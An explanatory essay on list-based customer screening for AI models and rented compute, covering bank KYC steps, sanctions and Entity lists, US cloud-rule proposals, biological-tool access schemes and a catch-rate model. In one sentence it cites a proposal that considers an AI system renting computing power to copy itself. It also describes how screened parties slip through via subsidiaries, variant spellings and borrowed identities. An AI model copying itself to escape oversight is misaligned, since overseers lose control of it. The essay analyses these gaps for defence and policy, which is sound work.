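# How much list-based customer screening can catch when dangerous AI capabilities are sold

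## What customer screening is and who would be screened for AI access

Customer screening means checking who buyers are before selling to them, and refusing some of them based on the results. Banks are legally required to do it. They call it "know your customer" (KYC), a term for a firm's duty or practice of establishing who its customers are before and while it serves them. Governments and AI companies are now applying the practice to powerful AI models and to the computing power that trains and runs them. Screening is appealing because the same request can be innocent from one customer and dangerous from another. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a security firm that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them. An unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same help.

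In its simplest form, customer screening compares a customer's name with a list of barred or suspect parties. How often this would stop a dangerous person or organisation from buying access to a powerful model depends largely on who is on the lists and who the dangerous customers are, rather than on the software.

### A bank's check in four steps

US rules, published online in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require banks to screen customers in four steps. First, the bank collects the customer's name, address, date of birth if the customer is a person, and an identification number, which for a foreigner can be a passport number. Second, it verifies those details using documents, such as a valid photo ID or a company's articles of incorporation, or other methods, such as checking a credit agency's records. It needs only "a reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Third,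 it compares the customer with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Fourth, it builds a risk profile of the customer and continues to monitor for suspicious transactions, which it reports.

The timing of screening matters more for AI than for banking. A bank may finish the verification and the list comparison within a "reasonable" time after it opens the account. If it finds a problem a week later, it can often still freeze the money, but an AI company cannot take back an answer the customer has already read.

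*Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force's (CFATF) text of the international standard, also requires the bank to understand why the customer wants the account. The bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on its papers.

People often say KYC when they mean only one of these steps, and the steps fail in different ways. The identity check, the second step, establishes that the customer is the person or company it claims to be, for example by passport and selfie. List-based screening, the third, compares the customer's name and details with a list. Behaviour monitoring, the fourth, means for an AI company judging customers by their requests, traffic, payments and computing use. A man with a genuine passport, no record and a plan to attack a hospital's computers would pass the identity check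 and the list comparison even if both worked correctly. Only monitoring could expose him. If a sanctioned arms dealer signed up with a cousin's passport, the list comparison would miss him because the software would look up the cousin, though a selfie might expose him. In guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, US bank regulators similarly say that identifying customers is "only one part" of a bank's defence against money laundering.

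### Matching a name, and two ways to be wrong

The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), the joint advice of thirteen global banks, defines screening as "the comparison of one string of text against another". A match produces only an alert, and a member of staff then checks the date of birth, nationality or address to decide whether the customer is the listed party. Because names vary with alphabet, spelling and abbreviation, banks can add fuzzy matching, software that also flags names similar to a listed one. Even so, the group concedes that screening "can never detect every possible sanctions risk", because there are so many ways to alter text without changing its meaning.

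The alteration can be very small. Mondaq's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* describes a British bank whose customer was under the UK's sanctions on Russia. The customer had opened the account with a UK passport that used a common variant transliteration of the name. The bank's software did not connect the two spellings, and 24 payments worth £77,383.39 went through in February 2023. The bank found out only because the variant spelling matched an entry on a separate commercial list of politically exposed persons that its parent company kept.

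That was a false negative, which is a dangerous customer whom the check lets through. The term also covers dangerous customers who were never put on a list, and testing the matching software will not reveal them. A false positive is a harmless customer whom the check flags, often because they share a name with a listed party. Looser matching reduces false negatives by catching more variant spellings, but it also flags more namesakes. Banks that follow the Wolfsberg Group's advice may keep "Good Guys" lists of cleared customers so that the same harmless people do not set off alerts repeatedly.

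### What the lists record

Sanctions lists are the most familiar kind of screening list. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes one in its *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*. It contains people and companies that targeted countries own or control, or that act for those countries, as well as terrorists and drug traffickers. Americans generally may not deal with any of them.

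The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send controlled goods and technology without a licence. It dates from 1997, according to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The original concern was weapons of mass destruction, but the grounds for listing have since widened to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The list now includes businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. It excludes US persons by design, so screening against it cannot identify a dangerous American. A few entries are only addresses, which BIS can list when several listed parties share a location or when it does not know the name of the party there.

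Companies also keep their own lists. Banks list names that staff have come across in their work, and the obvious equivalent for an AI company is its record of banned accounts. Such a list is useful only to the extent that the company can recognise a banned user who comes back, perhaps through somebody else's service. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, OpenAI has started to require intermediaries that pass on direct access to its models to bar any user whom another such platform has already banned.

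AI developers also bar customers from some countries. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model held on the developer's computers, and treats all others as unsupported. The list omits China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred firms that are majority-owned by businesses headquartered in barred regions, wherever the firms operate. A clarified version, which also covers majority owners and controllers who are individuals, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

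Nearly all of these entries rest on something already known about the party, whether an act, an affiliation, an owner or an address. BIS can add a party to the Entity List because it "poses a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, but it still needs "specific and articulable facts", which it would not have about a person who has made a plan and told nobody. Country rules need no facts about the individual customer, so they can cover a first-time attacker, but they also shut out everyone else who lives in that country.

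### Where a seller could run the check

Access to AI passes through several hands, and what each seller knows about the buyer differs a good deal.

Identity checks are weakest for consumer accounts. OpenAI asks users for government ID only "occasionally", according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company requests a photo ID and a live selfie for "a few use cases". When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in mid-2026 to allow for such checks, a spokesperson said that they applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). So most consumers never reach the second of the bank's four steps. If a company compares their accounts against a list, it has to use whatever name the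 user typed in.

Business customers who use the API are asked for more information, though not always. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what OpenAI may ask for before it gives access to certain models or features: the organisation's legal name, its address, a tax or registration number and its intended use. OpenAI may then check these against official registers and run "compliance or risk screening". One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a customer to return under a new company name. But an organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had.

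Developers are building stricter access controls for the most hazardous capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers get, describes a formal application, then checks on the organisation's legal status, security practices and staff, then logins with hardware keys. Avis reports in *Papers at the Front Door* (2026) that Anthropic already runs a similar scheme for security work, with three tiers, verification of every applicant and data retention to monitor for misuse. A list plays at most a small part in such a scheme. Applicants have to show a good reason for access, which is much harder than not being on a list.

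Cloud platforms that resell models sit between the developer and the user. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on running AI models are feasible, distinguishes the account identity that these platforms establish from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, an identity system ties each request to an account and a log keeps a record of the requests. This is enough to cut off an account, but not to establish whether the account holder is a shell company, a company with no real business of its own that is often used to hold assets or sign contracts for someone else.

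Smaller intermediaries make it even harder to tell who is using a model. Huxiu points out that a developer selling to a model router, a service that forwards requests to various models, sees one caller where there may be thousands of people. One such service, b.ai, drew more than two million users with blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required these intermediaries to get its approval, but a company that only builds a model into its own app does not need it.

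The last place to check is the compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, including the chips on which AI models are trained and run. Its dangerous customers are typically building models rather than using them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud firms then had no obligation to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips, and that foreign parties could use chips through the cloud that export controls kept them from buying. They saw rented computing power as a good checkpoint because the provider already meters it for billing and can switch it off at any time. They also considered that an AI system might try to rent computing power to copy itself, and wanted providers to verify that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute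 Governance* (2025) proposes that providers also compare verified identities with "global watchlists".

### The dangerous customers

Lists reach some kinds of dangerous customer much better than others, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

| Customer | On a list? | What the check has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Often, under its own name | Recognise the agency behind the name on the account |
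| Listed company | Yes | Match the name despite variant spellings |
| Unlisted subsidiary | Not by name, though a rule on ownership may cover it | Find out who owns the company |
| Criminal group | Sometimes the group or its leaders | Connect the person signing up with the group |
| Lone individual with no record | No, unless a country rule applies | There is no name to match |

List-based screening was made to catch a listed company that applies under its own name, which is probably the rarest case among customers who are trying to hide. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that companies from barred regions kept reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The BIS guidance of November 2025 says that a listing does not by itself extend to a legally separate subsidiary or sister company, although one that acts as a front for the listed party is likely breaking the law.

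State agencies have little reason to sign up under their own names. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

A lone attacker may have carried out the 2026 raids on South Korean banks, which took data on roughly 68,000 people from seven financial firms. According to Avis, the security company CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. Analysts traced the attacker through folders left open on the internet. The attacker combined a free Chinese hacking tool with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. If CrowdStrike is right about the location, Anthropic's country rule already barred this person, but they got access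 anyway.

Three harms recur in arguments for screening: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Egan and Heim worry that future models could enable non-experts to design and obtain biological weapons. Anthropic fears that firms controlled by hostile governments will use distillation and build tools for military and intelligence services. Distillation requires a great many answers, so if screening misses a customer at sign-up, the company still has time to notice. Someone seeking help with a pathogen might need only a few conversations, and could well be an individual with no record, who would not appear on any list.

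## What the proposals ask of cloud providers and model developers

Most of the detailed proposals for screening AI customers would have compute providers do the screening, partly because few companies rent out enough chips to train a leading model. Other proposals cover biological AI tools and would have the developer or host decide who gets access. Nearly all the proposals, in both groups, rely less on lists than the comparison with banking would suggest.

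### A check on the largest buyers

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers check only customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. They measure computing power in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's chips perform. In 2023 they suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing power used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. Customers who spend that much usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would know about most of them in advance. For the rest, the provider could convert the chip-hours on the bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. It might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it would cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

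This keeps the scheme small only if the threshold keeps rising. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to cover a handful of models at first. They also expected training runs to keep doubling in size every six to twelve months, which would make them 8 to 64 times larger after three years. They therefore wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. If it were still at its 2023 level, it would by now catch many companies that are far from the frontier.

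The threshold also limits which dangerous customers the scheme could reach. A state agency or a large listed company might spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run, but most criminal groups would not and a lone attacker could not. Egan and Heim accept that the scheme would miss smaller models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They leave these models to other safeguards, because checking every customer would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

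Above the threshold, the provider would record the company's legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address and directors. It would also record each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would verify these details in official registries and ask what the computing power was for. It would then watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, for example if a customer had said it would only run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one.

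The provider would also report to the government any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile. One suggested ground is a match with the Treasury's sanctions list or the Entity List. Others are much looser: a director affiliated with a research institute in a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. A new company that is on no list could meet several of these.

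Reporting a customer would not by itself mean refusing them service. To close the gap that export controls leave for rented chips, Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company on the Entity List could rent computing power above the threshold. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, arguing that it would lose US cloud firms business and push China to build its own computing capacity.

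*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the provider a larger job with four parts. The provider would secure the models on its machines against theft, and keep records of who used how much computing power so that investigators could trace an incident to a real person or company. It would also verify customers' identities and some of what they do, and enforce the rules by refusing or cutting off customers who broke them. If a government licensed AI developers, the provider could turn away anyone without a licence. A register of licences works in the opposite way to a sanctions list, because the provider refuses customers who do not appear on it.

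Heim and colleagues think that a cloud provider's billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell training from other work and to measure its size. To check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, the provider would need to see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues would also extend record-keeping to American customers at the frontier, whom the Entity List does not cover.

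### The cloud rule of January 2024

The US government has proposed a much wider scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would cover every US company that rents out basic computing resources. Its identity checks would apply to accounts of any size, including free trials. The bureau estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply. The lower figure covers the main cloud companies, and the upper one adds every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not resell cloud services.

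The central clause of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require cloud providers to have a written customer identification programme. The provider would first have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the rule would require no further checks, even if the customer were planning an attack.

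A foreign customer would have to supply a name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. The provider would also log the IP addresses used to access or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit. It would then verify the customer through documents or other means until it had "a reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, the same standard that banks have to meet. Verification should come before the account opens, but the provider could give the customer restricted or closely monitored access while it was still checking.

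Unlike a bank's check, the identification programme in the cloud rule would not require providers to compare customers' names with a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have seen no need for this, since US companies have to obey sanctions law anyway, but it also had a different aim. The programme's purpose clause refers to helping "law enforcement requests for such records", and providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account. According to the bureau, foreign hackers rent American servers, attack, and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. A record of a customer's real name would help investigators even if the name was on no list when the customer signed up.

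The proposed cloud rule would require providers to identify and verify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. This threshold is lower than that of the 50 percent rule, under which a company counts as listed if listed parties together own at least half of it, but the cloud rule does not add stakes together. If five people each own a fifth of a company, none reaches 25%, and the provider has to judge who controls it. The bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

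A foreign company that resells American cloud services would need its own customer identification programme, and the US provider would be responsible for it. This would work only if the company disclosed that it was a reseller. The provider would have to give the department the reseller's written programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem.

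**Special measures.** One clause comes closest to creating a new list. It would let the Secretary of Commerce bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a particular foreign country. The Secretary would first need reasonable grounds, such as a pattern of renting US servers for attacks. The process would be too slow to have much effect on a hacking group that changes servers every few weeks. The bureau wrote in its explanation that a decision would take effect after 30 days, but the clause gives providers at least 180 days to act on it. A decision also lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary extends it, so a ban might bind providers for only about six months.

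The Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification programme if it ran a good enough programme against abuse. The provider would watch for "red flags", including suspicious identity papers and odd account activity, and respond by closing accounts or calling the police. Sharing findings with other providers and cooperating with investigators would count in its favour. In effect, the bureau was prepared to accept behaviour monitoring in place of identity checks. Some commenters on an earlier notice had urged the bureau not to allow any exemptions.

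**Reports on large models.** A provider would have to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign person was using its computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the chips, and the measures against theft of the model. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring strong signs of such training. The department left the technical threshold to be set later. The clause would not stop the training or require providers to screen customers against a list.

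A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Although the rule is broad, it does not cover the most common way of using AI, which is to send questions to a finished model through an API. It applies only to services on which customers can run software they choose. Heim and colleagues also exclude model APIs from their definition of a compute provider. A hacker would therefore have to show identification to rent a server, but not to ask a chatbot to write the attack code.

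### What has become law

Commerce based the cloud rule on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The second, from October 2023, added the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. President Trump revoked the second order on 20 January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports and reseller duties but left the first order in place. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the whole rule as proposed and not enacted. It is unclear whether Commerce intends to finish the rest of the rule.

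One customer check has taken effect elsewhere in the supply chain, for companies that have chips made. The January 2025 due-diligence rule on advanced chips includes a know-your-customer vetting form, and the law firm Miller Chevalier noted in *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) that the rule remains in effect. Customers who only rent time on finished chips do not have to fill in the form.

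Members of Congress have tried to restrict those renters directly. Egan and Heim describe a bill from July 2023 that would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau, which is the blanket ban they advised against. A later bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead let the department require licences for remote access under the export-control system. Lists would then matter more to cloud providers, because a company on the Entity List would need a licence to rent controlled chips as well as to buy them.

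Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened export controls by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. If Chinese companies can lawfully buy more of these chips, customer checks by American cloud providers can keep less computing power from them.

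### Biological tools and who vouches for the user

Proposals for biological AI tools deal with access to the model itself. These tools predict or design proteins, genomes and viruses, raising fears that someone could use one to make a pathogen more dangerous. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) rated know-your-customer checks "particularly promising". It tied them to keeping the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can also monitor use and withdraw access. People who can download a model can run it without the developer's permission.

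Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort the tools into four levels of risk and ask for more evidence at each level. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and other experts. Level 1 needs no checks. At level 2 the tool's host confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution with a legitimate interest in such tools. At level 3 the host checks the person's identity more strictly, for example by a video call or a government ID, and looks for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4 the host examines the project, and may look at the grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

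Those requirements apply to downloading the full model. A user who reaches it through an API faces the checks for the next level down, because the host keeps control and can watch for unusual queries. So for the most dangerous tools, an API user needs a reason for access but no specific project, and for level 3 tools, an institutional email address could be enough. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are stricter with risky orders and often ask for a signature from the buyer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because a digital design still has to be made into a physical substance.

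None of the proposed checks compares users with a sanctions list. Instead, users above the first level have to show that they belong there, which can also work against honest people. Several of the experts interviewed warned that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the judgement.

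The three-tier scheme in *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) uses both a list of trusted institutions and lists of people and organisations to refuse. In the first tier, researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. Hosts would also refuse anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, the State Department's list of terrorist organisations or the Entity List, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. A lone individual with no record would pass those checks but would still need an institution to sponsor them, so the list of trusted institutions is nearly all that would stop such a person.

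In the second tier, software compares each design the model produces with known pathogens, and a person reviews the matches against the user's stated purpose. A researcher working on influenza vaccines could explain a sequence that resembles a viral protein, while someone who had signed up to study mitochondria would have more trouble explaining it. The third tier tracks behaviour over months, since a series of slightly odd requests can matter even if no single one does. Hosts would also share a register of banned users, so that someone banned by one host could not simply move to another.

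Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous users would get through. A well-resourced state could set up a front institution. A scientist with a real post could use the tool for legitimate work while slowly exploring what else it can do, and no access control fully solves that. They expect the scheme to work best against lone actors, which is almost the reverse of a sanctions list. This is plausible for people outside science. For insiders it depends on the second and third tiers, and they concede that nobody has yet worked out where to set the thresholds for those.

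| Proposal | Steps that use a list | Steps that use verified identity | Steps that use behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Sanctions and Entity List matches, reported to government | Company, directors and beneficial owners | Amount of computing, and fit with the stated purpose |
| Heim and colleagues | A register of licences, if a government creates one | Customers at frontier scale | Type and amount of computing |
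| Cloud rule of 2024 | Special measures only | Foreign customers and beneficial owners | Training reports, and red flags for exempt providers |
| Carter and Butchello | None | Affiliation, then identity, then project | Unusual queries through an API |
| Feldman and colleagues | Trusted institutions, government exclusion lists, shared register of bans | The institution confirms the researcher | Screening of designs, and patterns over time |

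### The case for the checks and the objections

Supporters argue for these schemes mainly on the basis of three benefits other than blocking dangerous customers at sign-up. The soundest seems to be better records. After an attack, investigators could ask the provider who had rented the server, and might also learn who else the attackers had targeted. If the attacker signed up with somebody else's passport, the name on file would be wrong, but the payment details and connection logs could still give them leads.

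The second benefit is early warning. Egan and Heim want the government to learn about a sudden jump in somebody's AI capabilities before the results appear, and to see when organisations linked to the Chinese military try to rent large amounts of computing power. The scheme can be useful here without catching liars, because a government may want to know that a company is training an enormous model even if the company uses its own name and has no bad intentions. Regular reports would also teach officials how the industry works, which Egan and Heim think they need to understand in order to regulate it at all.

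Deterrence is harder to assess. Feldman and colleagues argue that people are less likely to misuse a tool if they know the host can trace their activity to them, and that institutions will vet researchers more carefully if everyone there could lose access because of one bad endorsement. Both effects are likely to exist, but the paper does not measure either. Someone who uses a stolen identity or does not expect to survive the attack also has little reason to care about being traced.

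The Bureau of Industry and Security received 21 comments on an advance notice it published in September 2021, so many of the objections to its cloud rule were on file before it drafted the rule. Some commenters said that any such rule would fail because malicious hackers know how to avoid identity verification. This is the most important objection, but the bureau did not answer it directly in its summary of the comments. The best available reply is that a check can be worth having if it makes abuse slower and more expensive, even when determined attackers get past it, though the size of the delay would have to be measured.

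The industry complained mainly about cost. Most commenters expected the requirements to be a burden, and providers said they normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment. The bureau responded by letting each provider design its own procedures to suit its size and risks, and by offering the exemptions. Other commenters feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. Egan and Heim think that American dominance of the market gives the United States some time, but agree that the scheme would weaken if it stayed purely American. Heim and colleagues go further and say that success depends on other countries joining.

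Commenters also raised privacy concerns, asking the bureau to respect European and Californian data-protection law. The bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it judged burdensome and unnecessary, and proposed that providers restrict access to the files to staff who need them. Providers would still hold a lot of information about people who aren't suspected of anything. To find out which customers are foreign, they would have to question all of them, including Americans.

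Egan and Heim try to protect customers' privacy by relying on billing data and exempting small customers. Some providers now sell "confidential computing", in which even the provider cannot see what a customer is doing, and Egan and Heim expect a strong industry backlash against any rule that would seriously weaken such privacy. But a provider that cannot see what a customer is doing has to take the customer's stated purpose largely on trust.

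## Calculating how many dangerous customers a list can catch

A list stops a dangerous customer only if five things happen in a row. The customer has to apply to a provider that screens, and has to be on the list. The provider has to find out who the customer really is. The matching software then has to flag the name, and staff have to uphold the flag. If any of these fails, the customer gets in. The catch rate, meaning the share of all dangerous attempts at access that the whole screening process stops, is therefore a product of five fractions:

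catch rate = s × c × i × m × a

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of dangerous attempts that go through a provider that screens | 0.8 |
| c | Coverage: share of those customers who are on the list, by name or through a rule on ownership | 0.1 |
| i | Share of listed customers whose true identity the provider establishes | 0.6 |
| m | Chance that the software flags the match | 0.9 |
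| a | Chance that staff uphold the flag | 0.9 |

These made-up values multiply to about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 dangerous attempts, 800 reach a provider that screens, and 80 of those come from customers on the list. The provider establishes the customer's true identity in 48 of those 80, the software flags 43 of those, and staff refuse 39. The other 961 attempts succeed.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For example, m is the chance of a flag given that the customer is listed and the provider knows its real name. The multiplication is therefore exact even if the steps aren't independent. However, a provider can't use its everyday success rates as the factors. A cloud company might identify 98% of all its customers and still have a low i, because i covers only listed customers, who have more reason than most to apply under another name. Researchers can test m by feeding altered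 names to software, and i by sending in undercover applicants. The factors c and s are harder to measure because they depend partly on dangerous customers whom nobody has found.

### Which improvements matter

Perfect matching software would raise m from 0.9 to 1 and the catch rate from 3.9% to 4.3%. Perfect identity checks would instead bring the catch rate to 6.5%, and doubling coverage to 0.2 would bring it to 7.8%. If the provider perfected everything except coverage, the catch rate would still stop at 10%, because a product of fractions can't be larger than the smallest of them. For AI services, the smallest is probably coverage.

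Coverage is also hard to raise. A provider can buy better software, but to double coverage, somebody would have to identify as many more dangerous customers as the lists already contain. Some of these unlisted customers have not yet done anything that would justify listing them.

The 3.9% is also an average over customers with very different catch rates. For a listed company, c is 1, and the other four factors give a catch rate of 39%. For a lone individual with no record, c is 0, so the catch rate is 0 however good the software is. If one dangerous customer in ten were a listed company and the rest were such individuals, the average would be 3.9%. The 39% is generous, since it assumes that a company that knows it is listed gives itself away 60% of the time. If i were 0.2 for these companies, the check would stop only 13% of them.

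Airport security offers a close parallel. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, modelled a system that labels passengers as high or low risk and searches the high-risk ones more thoroughly. Leaving out random searches, the chance of stopping a terrorist is

p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁)

where p₁ is the chance that the ordinary search finds the weapon, p₂ is the chance that the thorough search finds it, and C is the chance that the system labels the terrorist high risk. Better labelling helps only in proportion to the gap between the two searches. If both are equally good, or equally bad, labelling achieves nothing. Martonosi and Barnett concluded that improving the ordinary search might do more than improving the labels, since everybody goes through it. The AI equivalent of the ordinary search is whatever a provider does with all its customers,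 such as refusing certain requests.

Multiplication favours the defender when any one of several measures can stop an attack. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, considered 18 obstacles to bombing an airliner, from police work to the chance that the bomb is defective. By multiplying the chances that each obstacle fails, they estimated that the full set would disrupt 93.1% of attempts by an undeterred terrorist organisation. Twelve of the 18 would each stop 5% or less on their own. One of these is the no-fly list with passenger pre-screening, which they put at 5%, a judgement made with little data on disruption rates. By their formula, removing this layer would lower the total only to about 92.7%.

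A customer list that stops 4% of attempts might be worth having as one layer of defense if it is cheap, but the other layers would have to stop nearly all the attempts.

### Fifty-four true flags among fifty thousand

Screening also produces false flags, which can far outnumber the true ones because most customers are harmless. Suppose a provider screens 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. The factor s drops out because all these customers are already at a provider that screens, and a does not apply until staff look at the flags. Multiplying the 1,000 dangerous customers by the remaining factors, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, gives 54 true flags. If the software also flags 0.5% of the harmless customers, it produces about 50,000 false flags, so only about one flagged customer in 930 is dangerous.

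A crude check can easily have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, describes a credit agency that compared only consumers' first and last names with the Treasury's sanctions list. Its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5% after it made changes that included requiring exact matches. The agency could not show that any of its alerts was correct. Sergio Ramirez, born in 1976, set off an alert for two men, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. A car dealer told him that he was on "a terrorist list" and sold the car to his wife instead. Exact matching also misses variant spellings, so requiring it probably lowered m.

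The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detectors. It defines a "false positive index" as the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught. In one of its examples, an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Even a test more accurate than any real polygraph, set to catch eight of the spies, would flag about 200 innocent employees for each spy caught. The index depends on the test's accuracy and the threshold for calling a result suspicious, but it depends far more on the base rate, the share of guilty people in the group. The index is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. In the AI example, one customer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the index is about 926.

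The argument also applies to detecting hackers. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, restates Stefan Axelsson's point from 2000 that software looking for intruders through unusual activity needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher thinks people still don't appreciate how low that rate must be. For the AI provider to have as many true flags as false ones, its screening software could wrongly flag only about one in 185,000 harmless customers, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% it flags one in 200.

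Still, the base-rate problem is less severe for lists than for lie detectors, because a provider can often resolve a name match with a second fact. Ramirez's date of birth should have cleared him at once, whereas a failed polygraph can't distinguish a spy from the innocent people who also fail. If each flag took five minutes to resolve, 50,000 of them would take about 4,200 hours, or two people working full time for a year. A company with 10 million customers could afford that. But a provider that has never asked for a date of birth has nothing to compare, so it would have to question the flagged customers, refuse them all or let them all in.

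Reviewers can be very good when the facts are on file. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested three open language models as first-level reviewers, using public sanctions lists and Turkish name variants. With a standard fuzzy-matching setup, the best model wrongly dismissed 1.5% of true matches and passed on only 0.4% of the falsely flagged customers. If a reviewer performed as well for the AI provider, about 200 false flags would remain beside 53 true ones, which a small team could investigate properly. But a rule that relied strictly on dates wrongly dismissed 49.1% of the true matches. With that rule as the only review, *a* would be about 0.51, and the catch rate would drop from 3.9% to 2.2%.

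Human reviewers are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, because people become more willing to decide that nothing is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which cutting the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report similar increases across many tasks and cite earlier work in which radiologists and airport screeners showed the same pattern as novices.

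Most of these experiments involved searching images, so the numbers may not carry over to comparing names and birth dates. Feedback also seems to matter, since in one face-matching task that Caruso and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. A compliance officer who keeps learning that alerts were false may be in a similar position, but true matches would be far rarer than the 1% in the original experiment. If a fell to 0.7, the catch rate would be 3.0%.

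### A refused customer tries again

A refused customer can apply somewhere else. If a listed company applies only to providers that screen, each has a 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 chance of stopping it, or about 49%. If the providers' results are independent, the chance that three in a row refuse it is 0.486³, or about 11%, so it gets in 89% of the time. With five tries, it gets in 97% of the time. If any provider doesn't screen, the company can go straight there, so s is of little use for customers who are free to choose their provider.

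Treating providers' checks as independent probably overstates the chance that a dangerous customer will be accepted somewhere after repeated applications. Providers that buy the same software and check the same documents will make many of the same mistakes and catch many of the same customers. If their results were perfectly correlated, a customer refused by one provider would be refused by all of them. The real chance of acceptance lies between these two cases and depends on how much a refused customer can learn and change before applying again.

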